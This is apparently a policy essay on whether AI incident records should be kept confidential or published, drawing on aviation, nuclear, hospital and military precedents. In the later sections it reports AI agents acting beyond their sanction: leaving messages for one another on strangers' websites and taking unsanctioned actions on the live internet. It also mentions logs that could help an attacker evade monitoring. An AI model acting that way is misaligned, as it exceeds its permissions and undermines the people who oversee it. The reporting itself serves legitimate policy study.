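The United States has notified ICAO that its law differs from Annex 13, so the NTSB could put full interview transcripts in the Austin docket that the annex would normally protect. American law still bars the board from releasing cockpit audio and lets it publish only the relevant parts of the cockpit transcript. Two countries with excellent safety records can therefore treat the same statement very differently.

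The European Union combines mandatory reporting with confidentiality. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours, and also provides for voluntary reports. National authorities may not record personal details in their databases. An employer may not punish someone because of a report, except for wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk. States may not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations that they know about only from a report, though national criminal law still applies.

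All these reports go into a central European repository. The public cannot browse it, but the regulation lets universities and laboratories that study aviation safety request information. An official decides whether each request is justified and supplies only what the stated purpose requires. The recipient may not use the information for anything else or disclose it without the provider's written consent. That condition could complicate publication, but the EU's AI Act has no comparable provision for giving researchers access.

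### Pooled airline data

In 2007, the FAA and the airlines began another system, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which combines public records with the airlines' safety data. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs a federally funded research centre, holds the airline data in de-identified form. The FAA's *Report on Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing* (2021) describes MITRE as the "trusted third party" and says the participants would not share sensitive data until MITRE had agreed protections with them.

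Supporters of confidential reporting can point to a long record of cooperation in aviation. According to NBAA (2017), the trade body for business aviation, almost 50 airlines took part. NBAA reported that in ten years there had been no known security breach, no enforcement case had arisen from the data, and no airline had left over privacy or security concerns. This is the industry's own account, but enforcement cases and departures would have been hard to hide.

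The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) system keeps both the content and the source of its safety information confidential. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that ASIAS analyses go first to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry. Even the National Transportation Safety Board needed a formal agreement to receive ASIAS safety information, and that agreement covers only summaries, according to Avionews' *US Aviation industry, FAA share safety information with NTSB*.

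In 2026, ASIAS gave university researchers limited access by inviting academic teams to compete in a data challenge. Teams must be in the United States, sign a partnership agreement and work inside a controlled computing environment. They can use an airline's proprietary data only if the airline explicitly agrees.

The FAA has extended the secrecy. The board that oversaw ASIAS has become the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, which has one chair from industry and one from government. FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) proposed to protect the safety issues that members submit, their supporting data, meeting minutes, and information on whether a company had carried out a safety improvement that the team recommended. According to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, the FAA has since made the order final, and the protection can last indefinitely.

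The FAA's reasons for protecting volunteered information from disclosure were that unchecked information may be wrong, that people could use it for purposes other than safety, and that companies would stop volunteering it if it were disclosed. Errors should be less of a concern once the team has validated an issue. But the FAA would lift the protection only if the team also approved the issue and included it in its safety promotion work, so the companies that supply the information help decide whether outsiders can read it. The order does not protect information about possible crimes, falsification or reckless conduct, and it lets the FAA release de-identified summaries.

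Restricting who can read incident reports can also do harm. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. According to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*, the NTSB found that limited access to and use of data on aircraft coming too close to each other had made it harder for government and industry to identify the hazard.

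Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, disagreed about the emphasis, telling senators in 2026 that the issue "was not a lack of data" but a failure to act on it (*Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*). Both views could be right, since people outside the FAA might have pressed it to act if they had seen the warnings. The same investigation also produced some evidence for confidentiality. The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said that many people had been afraid to talk to investigators, and that retaliation occurred even after she had been promised there would be none.

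### Hospitals

Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed outside body that gathers such material from many providers. Material the hospital prepares for this purpose becomes "patient safety work product". With narrow exceptions, litigants cannot obtain it or use it as evidence, and the public cannot get it through freedom of information requests.

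The privilege does not cover a patient's medical record, billing information or anything else the hospital keeps for another purpose. Someone who sues can therefore get the medical record but usually not the staff's discussion of what went wrong. A hospital cannot hide an original record by sending a copy to its patient safety organisation.

Researchers can receive work product for projects that the federal health department has funded or otherwise approved, subject to patient privacy rules. Material that identifies no patient, provider or reporter can be shared more freely. An AI law on this model would leave transcripts available to courts and protect the developer's own investigation of causes. That would at least preserve evidence that others could use to investigate the causes independently.

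### Nuclear power and the Critical Mass case

After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and share lessons. INPO circulates its reports within the industry and relies on candid comments from plant staff and managers. It also gave copies of some reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on the condition that the NRC would not pass them on without INPO's consent.

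In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a public interest group, requested those reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing the exemption for confidential commercial information. Under a 1974 test, such information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position.

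The dispute lasted eight years. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled seven to four that the NRC could withhold the reports. The court kept the 1974 test for information that the government requires someone to supply. For information given voluntarily, it asked only whether the supplier would customarily keep it from the public, as INPO did with these reports.

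The group had warned that an agency and an industry could agree on voluntary submission to avoid disclosure. The majority answered that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, objected in dissent that judges would no longer check whether a supplier's custom of secrecy was reasonable.

The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a South Dakota newspaper had asked the government how much each shop received in food stamp payments. The court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm, even for information the government compels. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, but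 left open whether the assurance is essential.

A voluntary report on a control incident, sent to CAISSI under a promise of confidentiality, would probably meet this test if the developer had kept its contents private. If the Super Intelligence Force makes reporting mandatory, developers could make the same argument about compelled reports, without having to show that a competitor would gain. Requesters have a newer argument because, since 2016, an agency must also reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects.

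INPO operates in confidence, but nuclear plant operators must separately report specified events to the NRC, which publishes those reports. The industry can thus discuss causes in private while outsiders still learn of these events from the operators' official accounts.

| Regime | What it keeps from the public | What an outside researcher can get |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS | The reporter's identity | Narratives of the reports chosen for full study |
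| ICAO Annex 13 | Recordings, statements, analysis and drafts | The final report; more if an authority allows it |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Personal details and the reports themselves | Selected information on request, with limits on use |
| ASIAS | Airline data and most analysis | Supervised use of data whose owner agrees |
| Patient safety organisations | Analysis that hospitals prepare for them | Non-identifiable material; more for approved projects |
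| INPO | Whole reports | Nothing unless INPO consents |

### What nine industries suggest for AI

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, draws on nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Their most useful suggestion is that policymakers who want both learning and accountability may need to build two systems, because few systems manage both. Learning depends on candour, while accountability requires names and possible penalties.

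When the aim is to learn from incidents, proponents of confidential reporting favour a custodian without regulatory power, such as NASA, which collects confidential reports for aviation. New York's financial regulator and Illinois's Attorney General do not fit this model, but CAISSI comes closer because it has no power to punish developers.

Wei and Heim support using mandatory reporting alongside confidential reporting. They think mandatory rules are suited mainly to severe harm, and voluntary channels to near misses and reports from people outside the company. They cite Kesari (2023), which found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average when states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. This suggests that the threat of consequences can also improve safety, perhaps because companies take more care to prevent incidents.

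The Aviation Safety Reporting System has proved difficult to copy. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Wei and Heim expect AI developers to be reluctant to take part as well, because they compete intensely and already share little about their models. Aviation's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. Close cooperation with the government could also lead officials to protect the companies they oversee.

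De-identification is also less effective when there are few frontier developers. It protects a pilot because thousands of others fly the same aircraft. A report about an unreleased model that escaped its test environment might point to one of three or four companies, even after the custodian removed the company's name. De-identification could still protect an individual engineer if many people worked on the system. The argument for confidentiality is therefore stronger for employees than for their employers, though most of the new AI laws are about reports from employers.

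The case for confidentiality is even weaker for the transcript. A pilot may leave out an embarrassing detail if the report could end a career, but an AI system's log records its tool calls whether or not someone will publish them later. Some parts of the transcript would still need protection, such as a user's private messages or an engineer's comments. If companies responded to the risk of publication by keeping fewer logs, the duty to preserve data that GovAI recommends would address this more directly than a promise of confidentiality.

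## The case for withholding on security grounds

Unlike the people who run confidential reporting systems, armed forces cannot assume that everyone who reads a report wants to prevent the next accident. If a report explains how a missile defence system mistook one object for another, an enemy who obtains it can try to cause the same mistake. A repair may take years, because hundreds of vehicles may carry the same radar or software, and troops may have to fight with it in the meantime. An enemy may need only one usable detail, and a researcher can often learn something from a summary, so people who favour withholding think that the person asking for release should have to justify it.

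Their second argument is that confidentiality helps investigators get candid answers quickly. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), the instruction that governs accident investigations across the US military, bases safety privilege on a national defence need to find causes quickly and accurately. After a crash, a commander may have to decide within days whether to ground every aircraft of the same type. If a mechanic who suspects his own work consults a lawyer before talking to investigators, other crews may take off with the same fault.

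The arguments for protecting information about a weapon's weaknesses and for protecting witnesses justify different kinds of secrecy. A weakness needs to stay secret only until someone repairs it or retires the weapon, but a promise of confidentiality to a witness has to last longer, because future witnesses will notice how investigators treated earlier ones. The United States protects information about weaknesses mainly through classification and witness statements through privilege.

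### Two investigations of one crash

The US military investigates a serious aircraft accident twice. The safety investigation exists only to prevent another accident. The legal investigation, which the Air Force calls an accident investigation, gathers evidence for lawsuits, claims, discipline and public release. Outsiders can read the legal investigation's report, but the safety board's statements and analysis are privileged.

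The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) lets safety investigators promise confidentiality to witnesses in aviation, space, guided-missile and friendly-fire cases, among others. They may offer it only to witnesses who seem reluctant to speak frankly, and the promise must be explicit and in writing. A witness who lies loses protection for the whole statement. The safety board usually starts before other investigators, and the promise covers only what the witness tells the board. The same account has no protection if the witness repeats it to another investigator.

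Privilege covers these confidential statements, anything derived from them, and the investigators' notes, analysis, findings, causes and recommendations, in draft and final form. The services may not use privileged material to discipline someone or decide who is liable, and they do not release it in response to freedom of information requests. A member of the Air Force who misuses it commits an offence under military law.

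The privilege does not cover plain facts. For example, an animation made only from flight recorder data can generally be released after a check for sensitive content, but it becomes privileged if investigators add their own interpretation.

The safety board gives its factual evidence to a separate accident board, which begins its own inquiry. Nobody may serve on both, and a technical adviser to the safety board may not advise the accident board on the same crash. The accident board does not receive the confidential statements, as the Department of Justice explained in a court brief, so it has to interview the witnesses again.

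Under the Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019), the president of the accident board has 30 days to finish the investigation and write a report that the public can read. The president must give an opinion on the cause, based on what the evidence makes more likely than not. In prominent cases, the Air Force aims to brief the families within 180 days of the accident. If the work is behind schedule on day 135, the responsible commander must explain the delay to the Air Force's chief of staff. The report then goes on a public website. These are targets, and the instruction allows extensions, but they are much shorter than the sixteen months the NTSB took in the Austin case.

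Congress added a right to earlier release in 1992. Under the U.S. Code's *Treatment of reports of aircraft accident investigations*, a service must release unclassified tapes, scientific reports and other facts on request, even before the final report. The service must first decide that the material would be releasable with that report and that early release would not harm the investigation or national security. The same law bars courts from treating the accident board's opinion on the cause as evidence, so people who write the public report also have some protection.

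| | Safety investigation | Accident investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Preventing another accident | Evidence for claims, lawsuits, discipline and the public |
| Witnesses | May receive a promise of confidentiality | Receive no such promise |
| Factual evidence | Shared with the accident board | Released with the report, unless classified or otherwise exempt |
| Opinion on the cause | Privileged | Public, but courts may not use it as evidence |

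This arrangement gives outsiders more than a choice between secrecy and release would. Scott Snook's study of a 1994 friendly-fire shootdown over Iraq drew heavily on a releasable record of this kind. But the public report may rest on less evidence than the secret one, since a witness may tell the safety board something and leave it out of a later interview. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the two boards agreed. Members of the accident board are allowed to see the safety board's conclusions only after their own report has final approval, and only if their normal duties require it.

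### Who may read the safety report

The Pentagon shares privileged reports with several groups outside the safety offices. Contractors can read parts of them for a stated safety purpose if they sign a nondisclosure agreement. They may see confidential statements only if they are directly supporting the investigation. Allied militaries and other federal agencies can receive reports under agreements that require them to protect the material and share their own. Since 1989, the chair and the senior minority member of each armed services committee in Congress have been able to read requested portions at a briefing, but they may not release them, even to other members.

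The Department of Defense has no matching arrangement for outside researchers. They may be able to obtain a sanitised report, from which a military safety centre has removed the date, place, serial numbers, names, confidential statements and anything else that could identify the accident. The findings and analysis are then no longer privileged. Some accidents are so well known or unusual that readers would still recognise them, and the safety centre may not release those reports. Researchers are therefore least likely to obtain the safety board's analysis of the accidents that attract the most public interest.

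### How the courts justified the privilege

The privilege grew out of a lawsuit over the crash of a B-25 bomber. The aircraft took off from Lowry Air Force Base in Denver on 17 May 1956 and crashed while trying to return after one of its pilots reported a propeller turning too fast. Jack Machin, the only survivor, sued the propeller's manufacturer and demanded the Air Force's investigation report, which an official had let him look at briefly without taking notes.

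In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit accepted most of the Air Force's argument for withholding an aircraft accident report. The Air Force's inspector general had told the court that investigators could not compel testimony and depended on promises of confidentiality. He expected witnesses to say less without those promises, and doubted that manufacturers' technicians would find fault with their own companies if others could use the technicians' reports in court. The judges held that privilege covered private parties' testimony in the investigation, conclusions based on that testimony, and the Air Force's deliberations about policy.

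The judges made an exception for what Air Force mechanics had found when they examined the wreckage, because they thought mechanics would do this work the same way even if someone might later use their conclusions in court. The court rejected the Air Force's offer to release only a narrow set of facts, with the mechanics' opinions deleted. It sent the mechanics' full reports to a trial judge to decide which parts were privileged.

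A second case tested whether people could get around the privilege with a freedom of information request. In 1973 an engine failed on an F-106B, and its pilot, Captain Richard Hoover, was severely injured when he ejected. He sued the companies responsible for the ejection equipment. The Air Force gave them the whole public investigation and some facts from the safety investigation, but withheld the confidential statements of Hoover and of the airman who maintained his parachute. Two of the companies then requested the statements under the Freedom of Information Act.

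In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the Air Force could withhold confidential statements made to its crash safety investigators. The Freedom of Information Act exempts internal government documents that an opponent in a lawsuit could not normally obtain. *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963) had protected such statements in lawsuits, and the justices reasoned that a requester should not be able to obtain them by filing a request under the Act instead.

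The legal basis is therefore firm, but neither case provides much evidence that confidentiality makes witnesses more candid. In both, senior officers predicted what would happen if the protection disappeared, and the courts did not compare witnesses who had been promised confidentiality with witnesses who had not. In *Weber*, the companies conceded almost all of the privilege claim, so the justices assumed that the statements were privileged without deciding the question.

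The NTSB gets useful interviews without this protection, and relevant parts of them enter its public record. But it can subpoena witnesses, according to an Air Force pamphlet comparing the systems. The Air Force told the courts in both cases that its safety investigators had no subpoena power, so the NTSB's experience does not show that they could get useful interviews without promising this protection.

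### Privilege and classification

Information is classified because its release could damage national security, regardless of how an investigator obtained it. A radar's performance figures can be classified even if nobody has given a statement about them, and a privileged statement may contain nothing secret. The Department of the Air Force handles safety reports as "controlled unclassified information" and sends classified accident reports over a separate secure network. A file can be classified, privileged, both or neither, so a researcher who overcomes one barrier may still face the other.

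Judges treat claims of military secrecy differently from other grounds for withholding. The *Machin* court was willing to have a trial judge read the mechanics' reports because it saw no substantial harm in doing so. It contrasted this with *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the government claimed to be protecting military secrets and the U.S. Supreme Court did not require it to show the accident report even to a judge.

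The two protections also end in different ways. President Clinton set up automatic declassification in 1995 with Executive Order 12958. President Obama replaced that order in 2009 with Executive Order 13526, which kept the system. It generally declassifies records of permanent historical value at the end of the year in which they turn 25. Agencies can exempt some material for longer, including information that would impair the use of advanced technology in a current weapon. Secrets about nuclear weapons and reactors can fall under the Atomic Energy Act, which is outside this timetable. Even after a file is declassified, someone has to find it and check it for privacy, privilege and other grounds for refusal before it can be published.

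The Pentagon allows the findings of a privileged report to be released when the accident is more than 30 years old, if it sees no harm to national defence or to the privilege. Even then, the Air Force withholds the analysis, recommendations and witness statements, which may be more restrictive than the law now allows. In 2016 Congress ended the freedom of information exemption for an agency's internal deliberations once the records are 25 years old. A requester could use this change to seek old analysis, but probably not confidential statements, because the *Machin* privilege for those has a different basis.

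### The B-29 report

The dispute in *Reynolds* began on 6 October 1948, when a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people aboard. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the accident report and the surviving crew's statements.

The Air Force refused, saying the aircraft had been on a secret mission. The trial judge offered to read the report privately, but the Air Force would not show it to him either, so he treated its negligence as established and ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court reversed his decision by six votes to three. It held that when there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, a court should not insist on seeing the document, even in private. The government had offered to let the surviving crew testify about anything unclassified, using their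 earlier statements to refresh their memories, and the majority thought the widows should have tried this first. The widows settled for $170,000, less than the trial judge had awarded.

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, but no one told the families. In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found it through a website that sold old accident reports. The report contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. Investigators had found that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields that its own technical orders required to reduce the risk of engine fires. They did not consider the aircraft safe to fly. They also described mistakes by the crew during the emergency and noted that the civilians had not received a proper briefing on how to escape.

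The families argued that officials had deceived the courts to conceal negligence. The Supreme Court declined to reopen the case in 2003, so they began again in a lower court. In *Herring v. United States* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled against them. The court read the Air Force's original claim as covering more than the electronic equipment. Officials could have believed that a detailed account of a B-29's failings or mission would help an enemy, so the claim did not amount to fraud. The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal in 2006.

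The appeals court had to decide only whether officials had lied, not whether secrecy was justified, and fraud is hard to prove after half a century. The B-29 was still in military service in 1948, which gives the Air Force's claim some weight. But the Soviet Union had already built a close copy, and it is difficult to see how Soviet officers could have exploited missing heat shields. A judge who read the report could probably have separated any secret material from the maintenance failures. The court ordered this kind of separation ten years later in *Machin*, but only because the Air Force had not claimed that the file contained military secrets.

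### USS *Thresher*

The loss of the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* is a better argument for withholding. It sank during a deep-diving test east of Cape Cod on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. A Navy court of inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst in the engine room. In its account, the flooding affected electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the crew could not force enough water out of the ballast tanks to surface.

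The Navy published its main conclusion that year but kept most of the record secret. The file described how deep American submarines could go, how they were built and how they behaved in an emergency, and the Soviet navy had a direct interest in all of these. Sister ships of *Thresher* remained in service for decades. The Navy itself used the findings to create SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on materials, welding and other work that keeps a submarine watertight and able to surface. The Navy has not lost a submarine certified under that programme. This suggests that a custodian can learn a great deal from an accident without publishing the file, at least when it has the money and authority to make repairs.

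That reasoning weakened as the submarines aged. The last of *Thresher*'s class left service in the 1990s, but most of the inquiry record remained closed. James Bryant, a retired Navy captain who had commanded a submarine of that class, requested the record under the Freedom of Information Act and sued in 2019. In February 2020 a federal judge ordered the Navy to review and release the material in monthly batches of about 300 pages. The pandemic delayed the work, and the first batch came out that September, 57 years after the sinking.

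Later batches included accounts of the search. The submarine *Seawolf* had recorded sounds that some readers took for signals from survivors, although the court of inquiry had concluded that people did not make them. The releases contained redactions but did not overturn the Navy's basic explanation. A reader could take this as reassurance that the Navy had told the truth, and also as a sign that it could have released much of the file decades earlier. Automatic declassification should have helped, since the records were already more than 25 years old when President Clinton introduced it, but regular releases began only after a retired officer pursued them with a lawyer's help.

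### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot, an American air defence system that uses radar and software to classify approaching objects, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March it destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April it shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. These cases are unusually relevant to AI because operators could run Patriot in a largely automatic mode.

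The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of the Tornado investigation in May 2004. Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's operators believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired. The investigators thought the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad because they covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. They also found that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's crew had a poorer picture of nearby aircraft because its full communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

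The American public account was shorter and more general. In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, released an unclassified summary of its study of Patriot's performance. The board reported that identification equipment had worked poorly, that batteries lacked a good shared picture of the airspace, and that operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system. It recommended more human oversight and control. It also noted that friendly aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the enemy had made only nine ballistic missile attacks, so even a low misclassification rate could be very dangerous to friendly aircraft.

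Neither summary gave the speeds, angles or other values that Patriot used to recognise a missile. Withholding these was sensible, since an enemy could use them to disguise a missile or provoke a false alarm. The summaries show that a government can explain the type of failure without publishing the details needed to repeat it. Anyone designing an automated weapon could learn from the summaries that broad categories, poor communications and excessive trust can combine to kill people.

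However, an outside researcher could not check the diagnosis without the radar data, the software version and the classification rules, which are the military equivalents of an AI agent's logs and settings. The researcher would need the same information to determine whether narrower criteria would have kept Patriot from firing on the Tornado, and how many real missiles it would then have missed.

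### Military AI records

The Department of Defense appears to have no collection of AI incidents that outside researchers can read, and it is not publicly clear whether the department keeps a single internal one. It sorts accidents into six main categories: aviation, weapons, space, motor vehicles, ground and afloat. None is for software or AI. If an AI system crashed a drone, the Air Force would record an aviation accident, because it counts unmanned aircraft as aircraft. A researcher looking for AI failures would have to work out from each report whether software had contributed.

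The Air Force keeps its reports in the Air Force Safety Automated System, which is online. Safety staff may let only people who need it to prevent accidents see the privileged part, and must keep records of their annual training. Outsiders can read the public accident report on a drone crash, if there is one, but not the safety board's conclusions about the software.

Events without damage or injury are harder to track. Suppose a targeting tool labels a school bus as a military vehicle and an analyst notices before anyone fires. Near misses like this are among the most useful, but the mandatory reporting rules mainly cover accidents that cause a certain amount of damage or injury. Air Force units can report lesser hazards voluntarily. The Pentagon requires a legal investigation of every friendly-fire case, so an AI version of the Patriot shootdowns would produce at least one investigation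 outside the safety system, though its contents could still be classified. The Pentagon is now also designing the process for civilian AI reports, and it may apply the same practices there.

### The argument applied to AI

The security argument is in some ways stronger for AI than for aircraft. An enemy who learns of a weakness in a fighter still needs a missile and an opportunity to use it, whereas someone who learns which words make an AI agent ignore its instructions may need only an internet connection, and can try them thousands of times. Several products may also use the same model, so one published transcript could expose all of them. Developers can usually change software faster than the Navy can rebuild a submarine, but their fix may be incomplete, because training a model to refuse one version of an attack may leave it open to a slightly different one.

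The record may also contain secrets unrelated to the fault. A full transcript can include the developer's hidden instructions, private user data, and the model's written reasoning, which competitors could use to train their own models. Logs can show which actions a monitoring system detected and which it missed, which could help an attacker evade it. If a model gave real help with a biological weapon, publishing the conversation would spread that help, and even strong supporters of openness would struggle to defend releasing that passage.

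These are reasons to withhold particular passages, and many of them expire. Security researchers commonly give a software company time to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak before the public learned of it, so explaining the flaw did not expose Copilot to that exact attack. A developer that has fixed a flaw has less reason to keep the description secret, although it may still need to protect users, trade secrets and other systems with the same flaw.

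The candour argument applies less well to AI incident reports. The *Machin* judges refused to protect the mechanics' findings because the prospect of release would not change how mechanics examined a propeller. Engineers who reconstruct an agent's actions from its logs do similar work, but an engineer's confidential account of why a team ignored a warning resembles a pilot's statement and has a better claim to protection.

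AI companies that invoke military practice are not subject to most of the limits on military secrecy. The Air Force keeps its safety analysis private but assigns a second team to publish the facts and an opinion on the cause. Courts can review its claims of privilege, and classified records have a date for declassification unless an official extends it. A private developer can withhold an incident record indefinitely without any of these limits. Its own files usually have no declassification date because the government's classification system generally covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. A developer that adopted the military model in full would have a separate team publish the same kind of report and would set a date for reviewing whatever it withheld.

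## The case for publishing by default

A private developer that withholds an incident record rarely has to tell anyone why. Advocates of publishing by default would have the custodian release the factual evidence about an incident on a known timetable and give a specific reason for each passage it withheld. The custodian could withhold an engineer's medical history or the working text of an attack, but could not withhold evidence out of a general fear of embarrassment or lawsuits.

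One reason supporters give for publishing by default is that the people exposed to an AI failure often never agreed to the risk. In September 2026, outside investigators found that OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another on other people's websites. The sites included a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal sites of Polish technology workers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Owning one of these sites does not give a person the right to see OpenAI's logs.

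Advocates also distrust the custodian's motives, because a company that describes its own failure may lose customers or a lawsuit. Publicity can change what companies do. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and a case in which AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. The mine records were on a government website before the filing rule, so wider attention seems to have mattered more than new information. A public file that nobody reads might achieve much less.

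Finally, a custodian cannot know in advance which reader will notice something. Within hours of the first news report about the German wiki, volunteers were looking for other sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). ITPro reports that six independent investigators found ten more. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own projects and found unauthorised edits there too, according to its statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces. A company choosing a few trusted readers would be unlikely to have thought of all these people. However, they worked from traces on the open web, so the episode does not show what they would find in a developer's files.

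A custodian can also miss incidents in good faith. Anthropic used an AI agent to search 141,000 transcripts for incidents and reported three. The company found a fourth only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

### How the NTSB's docket works

The NTSB's public docket is the most developed example of this approach. Federal law makes the board's investigative records public unless an exception applies. In a major investigation, the board divides the work among groups by subject, such as engines, air traffic control or human performance. Specialists from the airline, the manufacturer and the unions join these groups as "parties" because they know the equipment and procedures well. The board bars lawyers, insurers and claimants' representatives from taking part, and the parties need its permission to release information about the investigation.

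The head of each group writes a factual report, which goes into the docket with the supporting interview transcripts, photographs, maintenance records, flight data and test results. The parties may also submit proposed findings, which the board adds to the docket. A reader can therefore compare the airline's explanation of a crash with the manufacturer's.

A preliminary report usually comes out about 30 days after a major accident. The docket opens much later, either at a public hearing or once investigators have finished most of the factual work. No law sets the date. The docket leaves out the staff's analysis and draft conclusions, so outsiders can study the evidence before they know what the board thinks of it. At Austin they had about six months.

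The board publishes the relevant parts of the cockpit transcript at the hearing or with most of the other factual reports, but it never publishes the audio. Someone suing over a crash can ask a judge for more. Before granting the request, the judge must review the material in private, decide that a fair trial requires it, and restrict who may hear or read it.

Trade secrets are also protected, but the board can publish one to protect health and safety after giving the owner a chance to object. It can skip that step if the delay would be dangerous. When another country leads an investigation, the board must withhold its own records until that country publishes its final report or two years have passed, whichever comes first.

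Under the NTSB's regulations, the law that keeps its reports out of damages suits covers only the report in which the board gives its conclusions and the probable cause. Litigants may use the investigators' factual reports, and investigators may testify about the facts they found but not give opinions on the cause. A family suing an airline can therefore show a jury the maintenance history, but must find its own expert to argue that poor maintenance caused the crash. This lets the board state its view of an accident without deciding who pays damages.

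An AI docket on this pattern would contain the transcript, the model version and settings, the tool permissions and the results of any attempt to rerun the event. It would leave out users' private messages, much as aviation dockets leave out cockpit chatter. No public body currently has the job of compiling AI dockets, although some proposals for an AI investigation agency would give the agency that job.

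It is hard to say how much the docket has contributed to safe flying, because countries that keep witness statements closed under Annex 13 also have very safe airlines. But the United States has published interviews and technical evidence for decades without its investigation system collapsing, which one would not expect from some arguments for confidentiality.

### Nuclear event notifications

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes much less about each event than the docket contains, but much sooner. Its rules have long required nuclear plant operators to phone its operations centre within an hour of declaring an emergency. For less urgent events on a fixed list, such as some unplanned reactor shutdowns, they have four or eight hours.

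The commission then posts a short notice on its website, usually by the next working day. The notice names the plant and gives the time of the event, the rule that required the call, the reactor's power before and after, and a short description. It often omits the cause, because the operator may not know it yet. It also leaves out details that could help someone attack a plant. If the operator later concludes that the event did not need reporting, it can retract the notification, and the commission publishes the retraction too.

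For many of these events, the operator must within 60 days file a fuller report on the cause, the safety consequences, the repairs and any similar past events. The commission publishes this report too, so researchers can learn of an event quickly and later check how the operator explained it.

California's confidential form for AI incidents collects about as much information as one of these notices contains. The state could probably publish most of these reports within days without teaching anyone how to repeat the failure. The NRC also names the plant every time, so it doesn't have to rely on de-identification, which works badly in an industry with only a few companies.

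### Public AI databases

Without a docket or a public notification system for AI, researchers rely mainly on three collections.

| Database | How a case gets in | Who checks it | What an entry holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article | Human editors | Description, date, alleged developer and deployer, harmed parties, links, editors' notes |
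| AIAAIC Repository | Contributors and editors propose cases | Human editors | Summary, developer and deployer, country, sector, technology, purpose, type of issue |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software gathers and groups news reports | Mostly automated | Machine-written summary, reason for the label, links to articles |

Human editing limits the number of entries. The AI Incident Database assigned 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025, some of them to events that had come to light late or had waited for editors to process them (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2025). The OECD's monitor was adding about 330 reports a month that year (Anti-Corruption Report, *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*). AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has the broadest scope. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases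 in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) counted 1,009 incidents and 411 wider "issues" there in September 2024, on subjects that included job losses and misleading marketing.

The OECD's entries show how little technical detail a news story may contain. OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi Malfunctions on Dallas Highway, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a driverless car that missed a turn and tried to pull over on a highway. It names the frightened passenger but doesn't give the car's speed or software version. Federal databases of vehicle crashes and medical device failures have more technical fields, but they also contain redactions.

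An incident database entry can be much more useful when the custodian has published something. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The editors link to the institute's technical report, so readers can see that the entry gives the start of the activity as 26 July 2026, whereas the institute gives 25 July. Such a small mistake would be hard to find if the entry relied only on press coverage. The database also invites responses on its pages, including *Incident 292*, about Apple's self-driving test cars, so a company that objects to an account can reply there.

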